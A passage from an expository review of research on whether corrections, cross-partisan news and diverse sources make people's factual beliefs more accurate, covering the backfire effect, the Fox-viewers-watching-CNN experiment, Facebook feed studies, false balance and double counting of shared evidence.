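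Their result restores support for part of the older theory, but it concerns attitudes, not factual beliefs. It may matter most for people who encounter the other side mainly through insults on social media. Like Jern and colleagues, Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that polarisation can occur even when people evaluate evidence without bias.

The best-known social media experiment also measured attitudes. In 2018 the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues reported paying American Twitter users to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted messages from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side politically. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but the change was not statistically significant.

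Bail and colleagues measured opinions on political issues and did not test whether participants believed particular false claims, although people often cite their finding as a backfire effect. A Republican who became more conservative during the month could have learned several true facts, or none. The finding is good evidence that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation, but it provides almost no evidence about how such exposure affects the accuracy of beliefs.

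### Why false beliefs return

In 2015, 42% of Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. If people accept corrections, such beliefs should become less common. Nyhan helped to name the "backfire effect", in which correcting a false belief strengthens it. But in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he concluded that the effect is far too rare to explain why such beliefs persist. He also doubts that people are mostly giving insincere answers to support their side, because paying them for correct answers only modestly reduces false claims about prominent disputes.

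The effects of corrections fade. In April 2011, President Barack Obama released his full birth certificate to refute the rumour that he was born abroad. The share of Americans who believed he was born in the United States rose at once, but by 2012 it had fallen back to its earlier level.

People also go on hearing the false claim after they have seen it corrected, often from politicians they support. Repetition alone slightly increased belief in Swire-Thompson and colleagues' experiments, where people who read no corrections believed the false claims about 0.2 standard deviations more the second time they saw them. Three weeks after reading corrections, people still believed the claims about 1.2 standard deviations less than uncorrected people had at the start. But some of the claims were as obscure as the one about Marmite, and people probably didn't hear those again in the meantime, while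 Obama's birthplace remained a political issue.

Many people who read a false claim never see the correction. Nyhan cites a study of Americans' browsing before the 2016 election, in which only 3% of those who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy site also read the fact-check. An experiment in which everyone reads the correction therefore greatly overestimates how much fact-checking changes public opinion.

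Researchers are now looking for corrections that people remember better. They once worried that repeating a myth to deny it would make it more familiar and so more believable, but attempts to replicate this form of backfire have failed. According to the eye-tracking study *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* (2025), reminding people of the false claim when correcting it helps. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025) examines whether corrected beliefs last longer when people can later recognise that they saw a correction.

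### Accepting the fact and keeping the opinion

A person can accept a correction and keep the opinion that the false belief seemed to support. *Reliable Sources?* (Kraft, Davis and colleagues, 2021) separates three things that a fact about immigration might change: a factual belief, such as how many workers immigrant-owned businesses in the United States employed in 2019 (almost 8 million); an interpretation, such as whether immigrants create more jobs than they take; and an opinion, such as whether the country should admit more immigrants.

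Kraft and colleagues gave people the same article about immigrant-owned businesses, labelled as coming from either Fox News or MSNBC. Some participants chose the outlet, others got one at random, and a control group read nothing. The article corrected people's factual beliefs whether or not they had chosen the source. Opinions changed only among people willing to seek out a source other than their usual one.

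Kraft and colleagues suggest that encouraging people to use a wider range of news sources may therefore work better than fact-checks alone. That doesn't quite follow, because people who choose an unfamiliar outlet may already be more open to changing their minds. Persuading others to choose it wouldn't necessarily make them more open.

People can keep an opinion after learning new facts without being biased. Someone may oppose immigration because of housing costs or a wish for cultural continuity, and the number of people who work for immigrants has little to do with either reason. But Nyhan also describes less innocent ways in which people keep their opinions even as their factual beliefs become more accurate. They may accept that something bad happened but blame the other party for it, or accept a figure but say they distrust whoever published it.

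### What corrections cost in trust

Corrections can also reduce trust in true information. *From emergence to amplification*, a review of research on health misinformation, cites two earlier reviews that found no risk of backfire. It also cites experiments in which fact-checks and media literacy tips made people more suspicious of all information, true or false.

A news outlet that corrects itself risks its reputation. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues showed 2,862 Americans a mock Twitter feed in which the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) reported that a Toronto man had become an executioner for the Islamic State. The CBC and *The New York Times* had both published versions of this story and later retracted them. Participants then saw a second feed containing a retraction by the CBC, a message from someone else questioning the story, both or neither. The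 table shows the effects on two four-point scales, compared with seeing neither.

| Second feed | Accuracy of belief about the story | Trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| CBC retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Someone else's doubts | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Both, CBC first | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Both, CBC second | +0.57 | −0.14 |

The CBC's retraction reduced the share of people who thought the claim accurate from 63% to 19%, while the outsider's message reduced it only to 53%. But the CBC admitted that its reporting had fallen short of its standards, whereas the outsider only asked why two news organisations had relied on such a source. Because the messages differed in content, the result doesn't show that people believe an outlet's own corrections more than other people's.

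The loss of trust was small, about an eighth of the gain in accuracy when both are measured in standard deviations, but it still gives editors a reason not to retract. Once someone else had questioned the story, the CBC lost 0.06 points of trust if it did not respond and 0.14 to 0.17 if it retracted. Retracting before anyone else questioned the story did not measurably reduce the loss. Gentzkow and Kamenica's argument that competition brings out the truth depends on somebody gaining by revealing an awkward fact, but here the CBC was best placed to correct the story and lost trust by doing so.

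Readers may be right to trust an outlet somewhat less after it retracts a story, since a retraction is evidence that the outlet makes mistakes. But readers who have seen no retractions from a rival outlet don't know whether it makes fewer mistakes or just admits fewer of them. If they trust the rival more only because they haven't seen it retract anything, they may rely on the less accurate source.

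## What happens when people change their news diet for weeks

Much of the evidence in the backfire debate comes from people who read a single article or correction. Someone who changes channels for a month hears hundreds of claims, many of them repeatedly, and may notice which stories her usual channel leaves out. Several field experiments have changed people's news for weeks. In some of them people learned new facts, though their political opinions usually changed less.

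### Fox viewers who watched CNN

In *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for almost four weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. They modelled the experiment on Chen and Yang's payments to students in Beijing. They told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and very little CNN or MSNBC, and invited them by letter to take paid surveys. People then chose up to seven evening hours a week when they were willing to watch CNN.

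Broockman and Kalla randomly chose 304 of the 763 people who agreed and paid them $15 an hour to watch CNN. The other 459 took the surveys but were not paid to watch it. According to Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site that quotes the 2022 working paper, participants were 54 years old on average, 92% were Republicans, and they reported watching 14 hours of Fox a week. Broockman and Kalla had thought that such committed partisans might reject everything they heard on CNN.

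The researchers checked that people watched by sending them surveys at random times with quiz questions about the CNN programmes they had signed up for, and paid only those who answered correctly. The average score was 12.4 out of 15. Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, reports that participants watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week. They also watched less Fox, although nobody told them to stop and some may have recorded it for later. The experiment therefore measures the effect of replacing some Fox with CNN, which may differ from the effect of adding CNN to an otherwise unchanged news diet.

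Several factual beliefs changed. Compared with the unpaid group, the CNN group was less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes, or that Joe Biden wanted to eliminate all police funding. Both claims were false, so the CNN group became more accurate on these questions. Its members were also more likely to believe that other countries had contained COVID-19 better, and less likely to believe that Donald Trump's campaign was taking significant precautions against the virus at its rallies. They were less likely to expect Black Lives Matter activists to shoot more police officers if Biden won, but nobody could check that prediction at the time.

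Attitudes also changed modestly. The CNN group's rating of Trump fell by 3 points on a feeling thermometer, which usually runs from 0 to 100. Its members became more supportive of voting by mail and came to see COVID-19 as a more important issue than the harm done by racial protests. Their views on policing, climate change and race hardly changed. They did not trust Biden more or think better of CNN, and the experiment had no detectable effect on how they voted.

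Two months later, most participants had returned to their old viewing habits and had almost completely returned to their old opinions. Television records showed no significant increase in CNN viewing after the payments stopped. The Beijing students, by contrast, had come to trust foreign outlets more and kept reading *The New York Times*.

Broockman and Kalla think the changes faded because Fox's coverage renewed its viewers' earlier beliefs. That is plausible, but nearly everyone returned to Fox, so the experiment can't separate the effect of Fox's coverage from ordinary forgetting. By late November the election was also over and Trump was disputing the result, so viewers were hearing about different events. The results may not apply to Fox viewers who would refuse to watch CNN even if paid, and the quizzes gave participants a reason to watch more closely than most people watch television.

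### What each network left out

Broockman and Kalla attribute the learning to partisan coverage filtering, in which a network reports facts that help its side and leaves out facts that don't. During the experiment, CNN devoted 21,244 words to Trump's failures to protect Americans from COVID-19, while Fox devoted 2,086. CNN devoted 10,251 words to the severity of the disease, and Fox devoted 709.

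CNN also filters its coverage. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Kalla said so in an interview on CNN, and pointed out that Fox had covered the Abraham Accords about fifteen times more than CNN had. The Trump administration brokered these agreements, in which the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain normalised relations with Israel. "We do not assume that either network is more objective," Broockman and Kalla wrote. They chose Fox viewers because Trump was president and they wanted to know whether voters learn about the failures of a president they support. Under a Democratic president, they would have paid CNN viewers to watch Fox.

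A network can filter its coverage without reporting anything false. Someone who watches only that network may hold mostly true beliefs about individual events and still be badly wrong about how well a government has handled a pandemic. That viewer also has more to learn from the other side than someone who already knows both sides' facts but interprets them differently.

Milgrom and Roberts' model, in which opposed parties each reveal what the other would rather hide, describes this situation fairly well, but it requires the viewer to hear both. If she switches from Fox to CNN, she exchanges one set of omissions for another. In September 2020 she would have heard much more about the pandemic and much less about the accords. The CNN group did learn less of the information that favoured conservatives in the stories Fox covered most. Some of it, such as the claims about postal votes, was false,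 so missing it helped their accuracy. Broockman and Kalla sorted what people learned by which side it favoured, so their results don't show how much more accurate participants became overall.

The CNN group also disagreed more strongly, by 0.20 standard deviations, with the statement that Fox would discuss it if Trump did something bad. Knowing this is useful, because a viewer who expects Fox to keep quiet about a failure will not treat its silence as a sign that nothing went wrong. But it did not persuade many participants to keep watching another channel.

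### Following reliable news on social media

CNN was both a new source of facts and a source from the other side, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* (Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak, 2025) tested reliable news without the partisan opposition. In March 2024 the researchers asked 3,395 people in France and Germany to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks and to switch on notifications. About half, chosen at random, followed news accounts, and the rest followed accounts about subjects such as cooking, films or art.

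The French news accounts were France Info, a public broadcaster, and Hugo Décrypte, a popular news influencer whose coverage resembles that of mainstream outlets. The German ones belonged to two national newspapers, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Altay and colleagues chose all four accounts because they were reliable, generally trusted and not partisan. About 88% of participants uploaded screenshots proving that they followed both accounts, but only 48% proved that they had switched on notifications for both.

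Everyone took a news quiz and judged the accuracy of true and false news stories before and after the two weeks. The second survey included questions about events from those two weeks. The table gives the additional gain in the news group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Current affairs knowledge | 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Number of true stories heard of | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.14 |
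| Number of false stories heard of | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Discernment | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Trust in the news | 0.13 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| Feeling informed | 0.01 | −0.04 to 0.05 |

These effects are small. The gain in knowledge amounts to about one more correct quiz answer for every eight people. But two accounts are a tiny part of what most people see on social media, and participants were free to ignore them. The gain in discernment was larger, at 0.10, among people who followed both accounts and switched on all notifications. Those who followed the accounts without the notifications showed no significant effects, which suggests that the headlines in the notifications caused much of the gain. However, people who switch on notifications may also be keener to learn.

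Discernment improved because participants believed true stories more. Their belief in false stories did not measurably change. Their trust in the news also rose, but their better quiz scores suggest that they had not simply become readier to believe any headline, since greater trust would not help them know facts such as a minister's name. The test of false belief was weaker than the test of true belief. The second survey had seven true stories and only four false ones, and all four concerned events from before the experiment because Altay and colleagues could find no new false stories in circulation.

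Participants' attitudes towards political parties, the European Union, and the countries and peoples involved in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza did not change, and they did not become more interested in politics. Although they were better informed, they did not feel better informed.

Diversity probably contributed little to this gain. The two French accounts covered the news in much the same way. The two German newspapers lean in different directions, but both are mainstream, and the researchers did not choose them to contradict each other or the participants. The control group followed recipes and film reviews, so the comparison is between some additional reliable news and none. No one has tested whether one reliable account would have done as well as two, or whether two opposed partisan accounts would have done better.

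Wojcieszak has since worked on a related approach for people who don't follow the news. Wertz, Babińska and colleagues (2026), in *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, showed such people Instagram advertisements with verified information about climate change, COVID-19 vaccines, media literacy and elections. They ran 48 quasi-experiments and report that the advertisements made beliefs more accurate, though quasi-experiments usually give weaker evidence of cause and effect than randomised experiments. Here too, people received more verified information, and the researchers did not try to give them two sides.

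### News from the other side on Facebook

*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) comes closer to testing diversity itself. Levy randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to either conservative or liberal news outlets, then tracked which posts they saw, which news sites they visited and what they shared (described in an earlier version, Levy, 2019).

The subscriptions substantially changed the political slant of the news sites people visited. Those who saw news from the other side became less hostile to the opposing party, but Levy found no evidence that the outlets' slant changed political opinions. The main findings don't address whether people's factual beliefs became more accurate, and the money-game experiment gives little reason to infer greater accuracy from reduced hostility.

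Facebook's algorithm also showed people fewer posts from outlets on the other political side, even when they had subscribed to them. In the American Economic Association's example, a liberal who subscribes to MSNBC sees more posts from MSNBC than a liberal who subscribes to Fox News sees from Fox. A cable company, by contrast, doesn't remove Fox programmes for customers who usually watch MSNBC.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) worked with Facebook's parent company, Meta, to change the feed algorithm for a random half of 23,377 recruited American users. From late September to late December 2020, these users saw posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in their feeds. Meta's researchers took part, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

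| Share of posts people saw | Normal feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From sources on neither side | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| From sources that repeatedly post misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.15% | 2.81% |

People with the altered feed saw fewer like-minded posts but interacted with a larger share of those they did see. Nyhan and colleagues measured eight political outcomes after the election, including hostility to the other party, ideological extremity, and beliefs about election misconduct that suited a person's own side. None changed significantly. For seven of the eight, the estimate was within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The eighth, on candidates and voting, was slightly larger and in the direction of more partisan views. With so many participants, the researchers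 could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any outcome.

The null result is convincing, but the experiment added very little opposing news. On a typical day, people with a normal feed saw 267 posts and people with the altered feed saw 255. Based on the shares in the table, posts from the other side rose from about 55 to 71. But most of what people see on Facebook isn't about politics or news, and a conservative friend's holiday photo counts as a post from a conservative source. News makes up 6.7% of posts for the median American user. If that share also applied to the 16 additional posts, the altered feed added about one news post a day from the other side.

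This may also explain why Levy found less hostility and Nyhan and colleagues did not, since Levy's participants subscribed to actual news outlets. Nyhan and colleagues suggest other reasons for their null results, including that political persuasion is difficult during a presidential campaign and that three months may not undo the effects of years on Facebook. For ethical reasons, they also only reduced like-minded content, so their results don't rule out that increasing it would polarise people.

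### Knowing what the experts found and disbelieving it

Garrett, Weeks and Neo (2016) found in *Driving a Wedge Between Evidence and Beliefs* that many people kept partisan false beliefs even after learning the missing facts, so filtering cannot be the whole explanation for those beliefs. During the 2012 presidential campaign, they surveyed 1,004 Americans about four false claims, two that suited Republicans and two that suited Democrats. For each claim they asked what the relevant experts, journalists or fact-checkers had concluded, and then what the respondent believed.

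Among people who knew that most journalists thought Barack Obama was born in the United States, 90% of Democrats but only 67% of Republicans agreed. The gap was also related to the news sites people used. The table gives the estimated chance that someone who knew the experts' or fact-checkers' conclusion would still confidently believe the false claim.

| Person and false claim | Uses none of own side's sites | Uses them heavily |
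|---|---|---|
| Republican: Obama was born abroad | 3% | 31% |
| Republican: Iraq had weapons of mass destruction | 3% | 33% |
| Democrat: Mitt Romney was running his firm when it began investing in companies that moved jobs abroad | 3% | 10% |

Garrett and colleagues found no sign that partisan sites kept people unaware of the evidence. Heavy users of liberal sites had an 18% chance of saying they were unsure what fact-checkers had concluded about Romney, compared with 47% for people who used no liberal sites. But among respondents who gave an answer, heavy users had a 5% chance of describing the conclusion correctly, compared with 35% for non-users. Partisan sites had no such effect on what people thought the evidence showed about Obama's birthplace or Iraq's weapons.

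These are survey results, so people who already held a false belief may have sought out sites that supported it. The researchers questioned the same people up to three times, and the answers suggest that site use and beliefs influenced each other. Use of conservative sites predicted a later fall in accuracy about Obama's birthplace, and at other points people's beliefs predicted which sites they used. Over half the respondents never visited partisan sites and another fifth rarely did, so the estimates for heavy users are based on few people.

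Readers can also know an expert's conclusion without having a reason to accept it. A reader who thinks most journalists are biased can know what they believe about Obama's birthplace and still not believe it herself. Garrett and colleagues suggest that partisan outlets encourage this by attacking the credibility of opponents and experts. Another source would help such a reader only if she trusted it or if it gave her evidence she could judge for herself.

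They also argued that outlets were unlikely to omit important facts, because competitors would expose the omissions and damage the outlets' reputations. The word counts from Fox and CNN suggest that outlets do omit such facts, at least on television, where viewers seldom watch the competing channel. The two accounts fit different kinds of dispute. By 2012 Americans had been arguing about Obama's birthplace and Iraq's weapons for years, so even loyal readers of partisan sites had probably heard the other side. In September 2020 the facts about the pandemic were new, and a regular Fox viewer could easily have missed them.

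### Reliable sources and opposing sources

The clearest gains in accuracy came from reliable sources that supplied facts people had not heard. The news accounts in France and Germany did this without opposing anyone's politics. CNN did it for Fox viewers on subjects that Fox neglected, and by the same reasoning Fox could do it for CNN viewers on subjects such as the Abraham Accords. An opposing outlet is a good place to look for facts that one's own side leaves out, but it probably has omissions and errors of its own.

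The Facebook results are compatible with these gains. Levy's main results concern opinions and hostility, and the French and German participants learned facts without changing their political feelings either. Nyhan and colleagues measured factual beliefs about the election, and CNN had changed Fox viewers' minds on that subject. But the Fox viewers watched nearly six hours of CNN a week and had to answer questions about it, while the Facebook users saw perhaps one more news post a day from the other side and could scroll past it. The Facebook users also answered the survey after the election, when Trump was claiming fraud every day.

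None of these experiments compared equally reliable sources that differed only in whether they matched the reader's politics. To do that, researchers could randomly assign conservatives and liberals to read either a careful conservative newspaper or an equally careful liberal one for a month. They would then need to test everyone on facts that only one of the newspapers covered and on false claims that suited each side.

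## How people weigh sources that disagree

A reader of two conflicting articles has to decide how much weight to give each. Ideally, she would weigh sources by how often they are right and ignore mere repetition. In experiments, people tend to give a lone dissenter too much weight and to treat copies as new evidence. They also rely too heavily on their own first guess, although listening to someone else usually makes their estimates more accurate.

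### False balance

If a journalist quotes one expert on each side of a question that most experts consider settled, readers may think the experts are evenly split. One possible remedy is to tell readers how many experts hold each view. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested whether this false balance still misleads people who have that information.

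Koehler used the real answers of a panel of leading American economists. Each of 393 participants saw one of the four statements below, along with the percentages of economists who agreed, were uncertain or disagreed. Some participants also read a short comment from an economist who agreed and another from one who disagreed.

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
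| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why typical US wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

People who read the comments perceived less agreement among the economists on the carbon tax and taxi fares than people who saw only the percentages. They were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough on these two questions to guide government policy. The comments had little effect on how much agreement people perceived on the two disputed statements.

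The dissenting comments on the carbon tax and taxi fares expressed little actual disagreement. The economist who disagreed about taxi fares wrote, "This is probably a good policy, but some people will lose." The one who disagreed about the carbon tax objected that a large enough tax wasn't feasible worldwide, which doesn't contradict the claim that a tax would be cheaper than fuel-economy rules. A careful reader could have concluded that the percentages understated how much the economists agreed.

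Koehler also ran three studies in which people estimated the overall review scores of unnamed films from the numbers of positive, mixed and negative reviews. Adding excerpts from the best and worst reviews lowered the average estimate for good films by only 1.6 to 4.9 points out of 100. But in the one study that asked how much the critics agreed, people who had read the excerpts judged agreement to be about one standard deviation lower. Some of them may have been describing only the two excerpts, which did disagree.

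These results concern what participants think experts believe, which may differ from the participants' own beliefs. Koehler also chose subjects on which few participants probably had strong opinions. Someone who already has a firm view on climate change might dismiss a dissenting expert more easily, or welcome one.

### Weight-of-evidence statements

A weight-of-evidence statement tells readers how many experts or studies support each side. The BBC and the American broadcaster NPR advise their journalists to make clear where the weight of evidence lies. Koehler reports that such statements reduced the effect of false balance in earlier experiments, several of them on the discredited link between vaccines and autism. Vague wording, such as describing a dissenter only as one of the few experts who disagree, may not remove the effect completely. In one experiment, a statement with figures did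 more to correct readers' own beliefs about vaccines when it appeared beside a photograph of scientists who held the majority view.

In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and the psychologist David Rapp (2021) found that reading a contrarian view made people think experts agreed less, even when the consensus view appeared alongside it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. But participants gave the contrarians less weight when they then read a statement emphasising the expert consensus, according to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*.

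*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) describes two ways broadcasters can also convey the weight of evidence. They can invite more defenders of the scientific consensus than deniers, or warn the audience about false balance before a discussion begins. The first approach shows viewers something closer to the real distribution of opinion, but a panel that matched the economists' views on the carbon tax would need nearly fifty supporters for each opponent.

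Weight-of-evidence statements help only if someone knows which view the evidence favours. For a story published this morning, there may be no count of expert opinion to report. A count can also overstate the evidence if many of the experts rely on the same study.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People often fail to allow for shared evidence even when they know about it, an error economists call correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann measured it in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), using a task with a correct answer. Participants, mostly students in Bonn, estimated how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more if they came close. Four equally reliable computers each produced an independent estimate.

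One group saw all four computers' estimates. The other saw computer A's estimate and three averages, each of A's estimate and one other computer's. News reports can overlap in the same way if several newspapers each combine the same press agency report with one source of their own.

In one round, the true number was 10 and the computers estimated 12, 9, 10 and 0. The second group therefore saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They knew how the averages worked, so they could double 10.5 and subtract 12 to recover the estimate of 9, and do the same for the others. The four original estimates average 7.75. Someone who averages the numbers on the screen gets 9.88, because this gives computer A five times as much weight as each of the others.

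The table gives results for four of the ten rounds, from an earlier version of the study with 140 participants, Enke and Zimmermann (2013).

| True number | Average of the four original estimates | Average of the overlapping numbers | Median answer, independent estimates | Median answer, overlapping numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.75 | 9.88 | 7.95 | 9.2 |
| 88 | 71.25 | 96.63 | 71.25 | 88.15 |
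| 10,000 | 7,232 | 4,888 | 7,232 | 6,395 |
| 46,422 | 38,911 | 25,625 | 38,889 | 30,054 |

In the first two rows, double counting brought people closer to the truth because computer A's overestimate happened to offset a very low estimate from another computer. Overall, it did not help them. In the later version, with 47 people in each group, those who saw overlapping numbers earned €10.25 on average, compared with €12.92 for the others. On a scale from 0 (no double counting) to 1 (complete double counting), Enke and Zimmermann put the median participant at 0.68 with overlapping numbers and 0.05 with independent ones, and tripling the rewards made almost no difference.

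Even complete double counting is better than relying on computer A alone. If the computers' errors are independent and equally large, averaging all four estimates reduces the expected squared error to 25% of that of a single estimate. Averaging the overlapping numbers reduces it to 44%, about the same as averaging 2.3 independent estimates. But a reader who believes she has four independent sources will be too confident in her answer.

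Most participants could do the arithmetic but seem to have overlooked the need for it. When the researchers multiplied three of the four original estimates by 1.5 and said so, people corrected for it almost perfectly. When they added a hint to the overlapping version, "Think carefully about what the intermediaries do!", median double counting fell from 0.68 to 0.09. Newspaper readers usually face a harder task, because they must first discover that two articles share a source.

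### One expert in four articles

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, found a similar error with written articles. They asked 240 Americans to read invented news articles about Japan's economy and rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that the economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side.

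Agreement was 15 points higher among participants who read four optimistic articles citing four different experts than among those who read one article on each side. It was 13 points higher when all four articles cited the same expert. The 2-point difference between these two groups was not significant. Participants could generally identify which experts the articles had cited, so they had not missed the repetition.

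Giving the repeated expert some extra weight can be reasonable, because if four journalists all chose to consult the same person, she may be unusually well qualified. Yousif and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with student essays about a Swedish tax proposal. The students could not have checked the claims themselves, and every favourable essay contained the same six facts, so additional essays added no new facts. Four essays citing one source still raised agreement by 11 points, compared with 12 for four essays citing different sources.

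In a further experiment, participants first said whether articles would be more believable if each cited its own source or if they all cited the same one. Half chose separate sources, 16% chose the same source and a third saw no difference. Among those who chose separate sources, four experts raised agreement by 20 points and one repeated expert raised it by 14. The difference was not significant, but each group had only about 40 people, so it remains possible that some of them partly discounted the repetition.

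People did discount repetition when the articles concerned a bear on a school campus. Accounts from several students who each saw the bear raised belief by 23 points, while several articles quoting the same student raised it by only 4. Perhaps it is easier to see that four reports of one sighting count as only one piece of evidence than to see the same about four reports of one economist's forecast.

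Participants could not have worked out a correct answer on any of these topics except the bear, so the experiments measure persuasion rather than accuracy. The problem also arises outside the laboratory. Yousif and colleagues cite a study of blogs that deny climate change, which found that more than 80% relied on claims about polar bears from one person who had never done any relevant research.

### Taking advice

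A reader who already has an opinion must also decide how far to move towards someone else's. The psychologist Ilan Yaniv and colleagues studied this by asking people for numerical estimates, such as the year of a historical event. Participants then saw another person's estimate and could revise their own. On average, they gave the other person's estimate about 30% of the weight, and even less when it was far from their own. Yaniv argues that people favour their own opinion because they know the reasons for it but seldom know the adviser's reasons.

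Giving advice more weight would usually help, because two people's errors often partly cancel out. The Suez Canal opened in 1869. If one person guesses 1850 and another guesses 1880, they are 19 and 11 years out, but their average, 1865, is only 4 years out. If they guess 1850 and 1840, both too early, their average is 24 years out, which is the average of their errors of 19 and 29. Averaging two estimates never produces an error larger than the average of their errors, and the error is smaller whenever the truth lies between the estimates.

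Underweighting advice reduces its benefit less than one might expect, provided people give it some weight every time. If two people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, giving both estimates equal weight reduces the typical error (measured as the root mean square) by 29%, and a 70–30 split reduces it by 24%. But the 70% weight people give their own answer is an average, and they often either keep their answer unchanged or meet the other person halfway. Someone who ignores advice on four questions in ten and splits the difference on the rest also gives their own answer 70% of the weight on average, but this reduces their typical error by only 16%.

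Equal weighting can also be a mistake. If the errors are independent, averaging makes a person less accurate once the adviser's typical error is more than about 1.7 times her own. Averaging is the wrong rule for probabilities too, because under the odds formula two independent sources that agree should leave a reader more confident than either would alone.

### Advice within one party

Other people's estimates can help even if they all come from the same political side. In 2019, Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola reported two online experiments in which Democrats and Republicans answered factual questions with numerical answers, on topics that tend to divide the parties, such as unemployment. Participants saw estimates from other members of their own party and could then revise their answers. Both parties became more accurate, and their answers moved closer together.

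Becker and colleagues' explanation is that people with more accurate estimates tend to revise them less, so they pull the others towards the truth. Suppose the right answer is 100 and five Republicans guess 100, 140, 150, 160 and 200, for an average of 150. If the first keeps her answer and everyone else moves halfway to the average, the new answers are 100, 145, 150, 155 and 175, and the average falls to 145. If all five had moved halfway, the average would have stayed at 150.

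The experiments did not compare single-party groups with mixed groups, which might correct biases that everyone in one party shares. Participants also exchanged numbers, which is quite different from arguing about politics. But the result is a good reason not to assume that people can learn only from the other side, because a second opinion from an ally is also useful if the ally reached it independently.

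### Contradictory health news

News reports have linked coffee, wine and fish to both health benefits and health risks. In a 2014 survey study, the communication researcher Rebekah Nagler found that Americans who had seen more of this contradictory news were more confused about what to eat and more likely to believe that nutrition scientists keep changing their minds. People with these beliefs tended to doubt other health advice, including uncontroversial advice to exercise and eat fruit and vegetables.

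Confused people may notice contradictions more, so the survey could not establish cause and effect. Nagler and colleagues later ran an experiment in which American adults saw either conflicting or consistent health news on two occasions, then saw messages recommending healthy behaviour that experts do not dispute. The conflicting news made people more confused and less receptive to the later messages, even though these were about different subjects.

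People who see conflicting studies of wine can sensibly become less certain about its health effects, but they have less reason to lose trust in advice about vegetables, because the evidence for that advice has not changed. Still, someone who knows little about nutrition might reasonably treat repeated reversals in dietary advice as evidence that nutritionists are often wrong. To avoid overreacting, they would need to know which recommendations rest on conflicting evidence.

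### Two viewpoints in one article

People who read an article that presents both sides will come across both, but they may not give both a fair hearing. *Diverse news, diverse perceptions?* (Beckers, 2025) describes an experiment with 987 adults in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, that used articles about higher parcel delivery charges and more places for asylum seekers. Different versions quoted an expert, a civil society group's representative or both, and presented arguments for the change, against it or on both sides. Another version quoted nobody.

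| Viewpoints in the article | Average support for the change, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| In favour | 3.72 |
| Against | 3.12 |
| Both | 3.53 |
| None | 3.54 |

On average, the opposing arguments cancelled each other out. But right-leaning readers were less supportive than left-leaning ones whichever version of the article they read, and this difference was largest when the article contained both viewpoints. Beckers concludes that readers who see several viewpoints mainly consider those they already agree with.

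The evidence for that conclusion is weak. It depends on one of eleven effects in the same analysis, with a reported p-value of 0.050, and the published test statistic implies about 0.054. Beckers asked people about their political position but not what they thought about parcel charges or asylum centres before reading, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's opinion changed. There is also no correct level of support for a policy, so the results can't show whether beliefs became more accurate.

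Readers were not very good at recognising whether an article gave both sides. They noticed the number of people quoted more than the number of viewpoints. When an article quoted two people who both opposed the change, readers considered it as diverse as one in which the two disagreed. *Does News Diversity Work Among Audiences?* (Hendrickx, Beckers and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) reports a smaller Flemish experiment with 208 people, in which readers did notice when an article contained opposing viewpoints. However, they rated a one-sided article as no less diverse than one with no viewpoints, and found one-sided articles more credible when they agreed with the view presented.

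### When a display of disagreement informs

Whether two conflicting quotations are evidence of divided expert opinion depends on how the journalist chose them. If a journalist calls two members of Koehler's panel at random, the chance that one agrees and the other disagrees is about 4% on the carbon tax (2 × 0.93 × 0.02) and about 27% on the minimum wage (2 × 0.38 × 0.36). Conflict between two randomly chosen economists is about seven times as likely on the minimum wage, so it is good evidence that economists are divided. If the journalist looked for one economist on each side, the conflict is no evidence of division, as with hand-picked studies of the death penalty. The same is true of conflict in AI debate, because the two systems argue for opposite answers however strong the evidence is.

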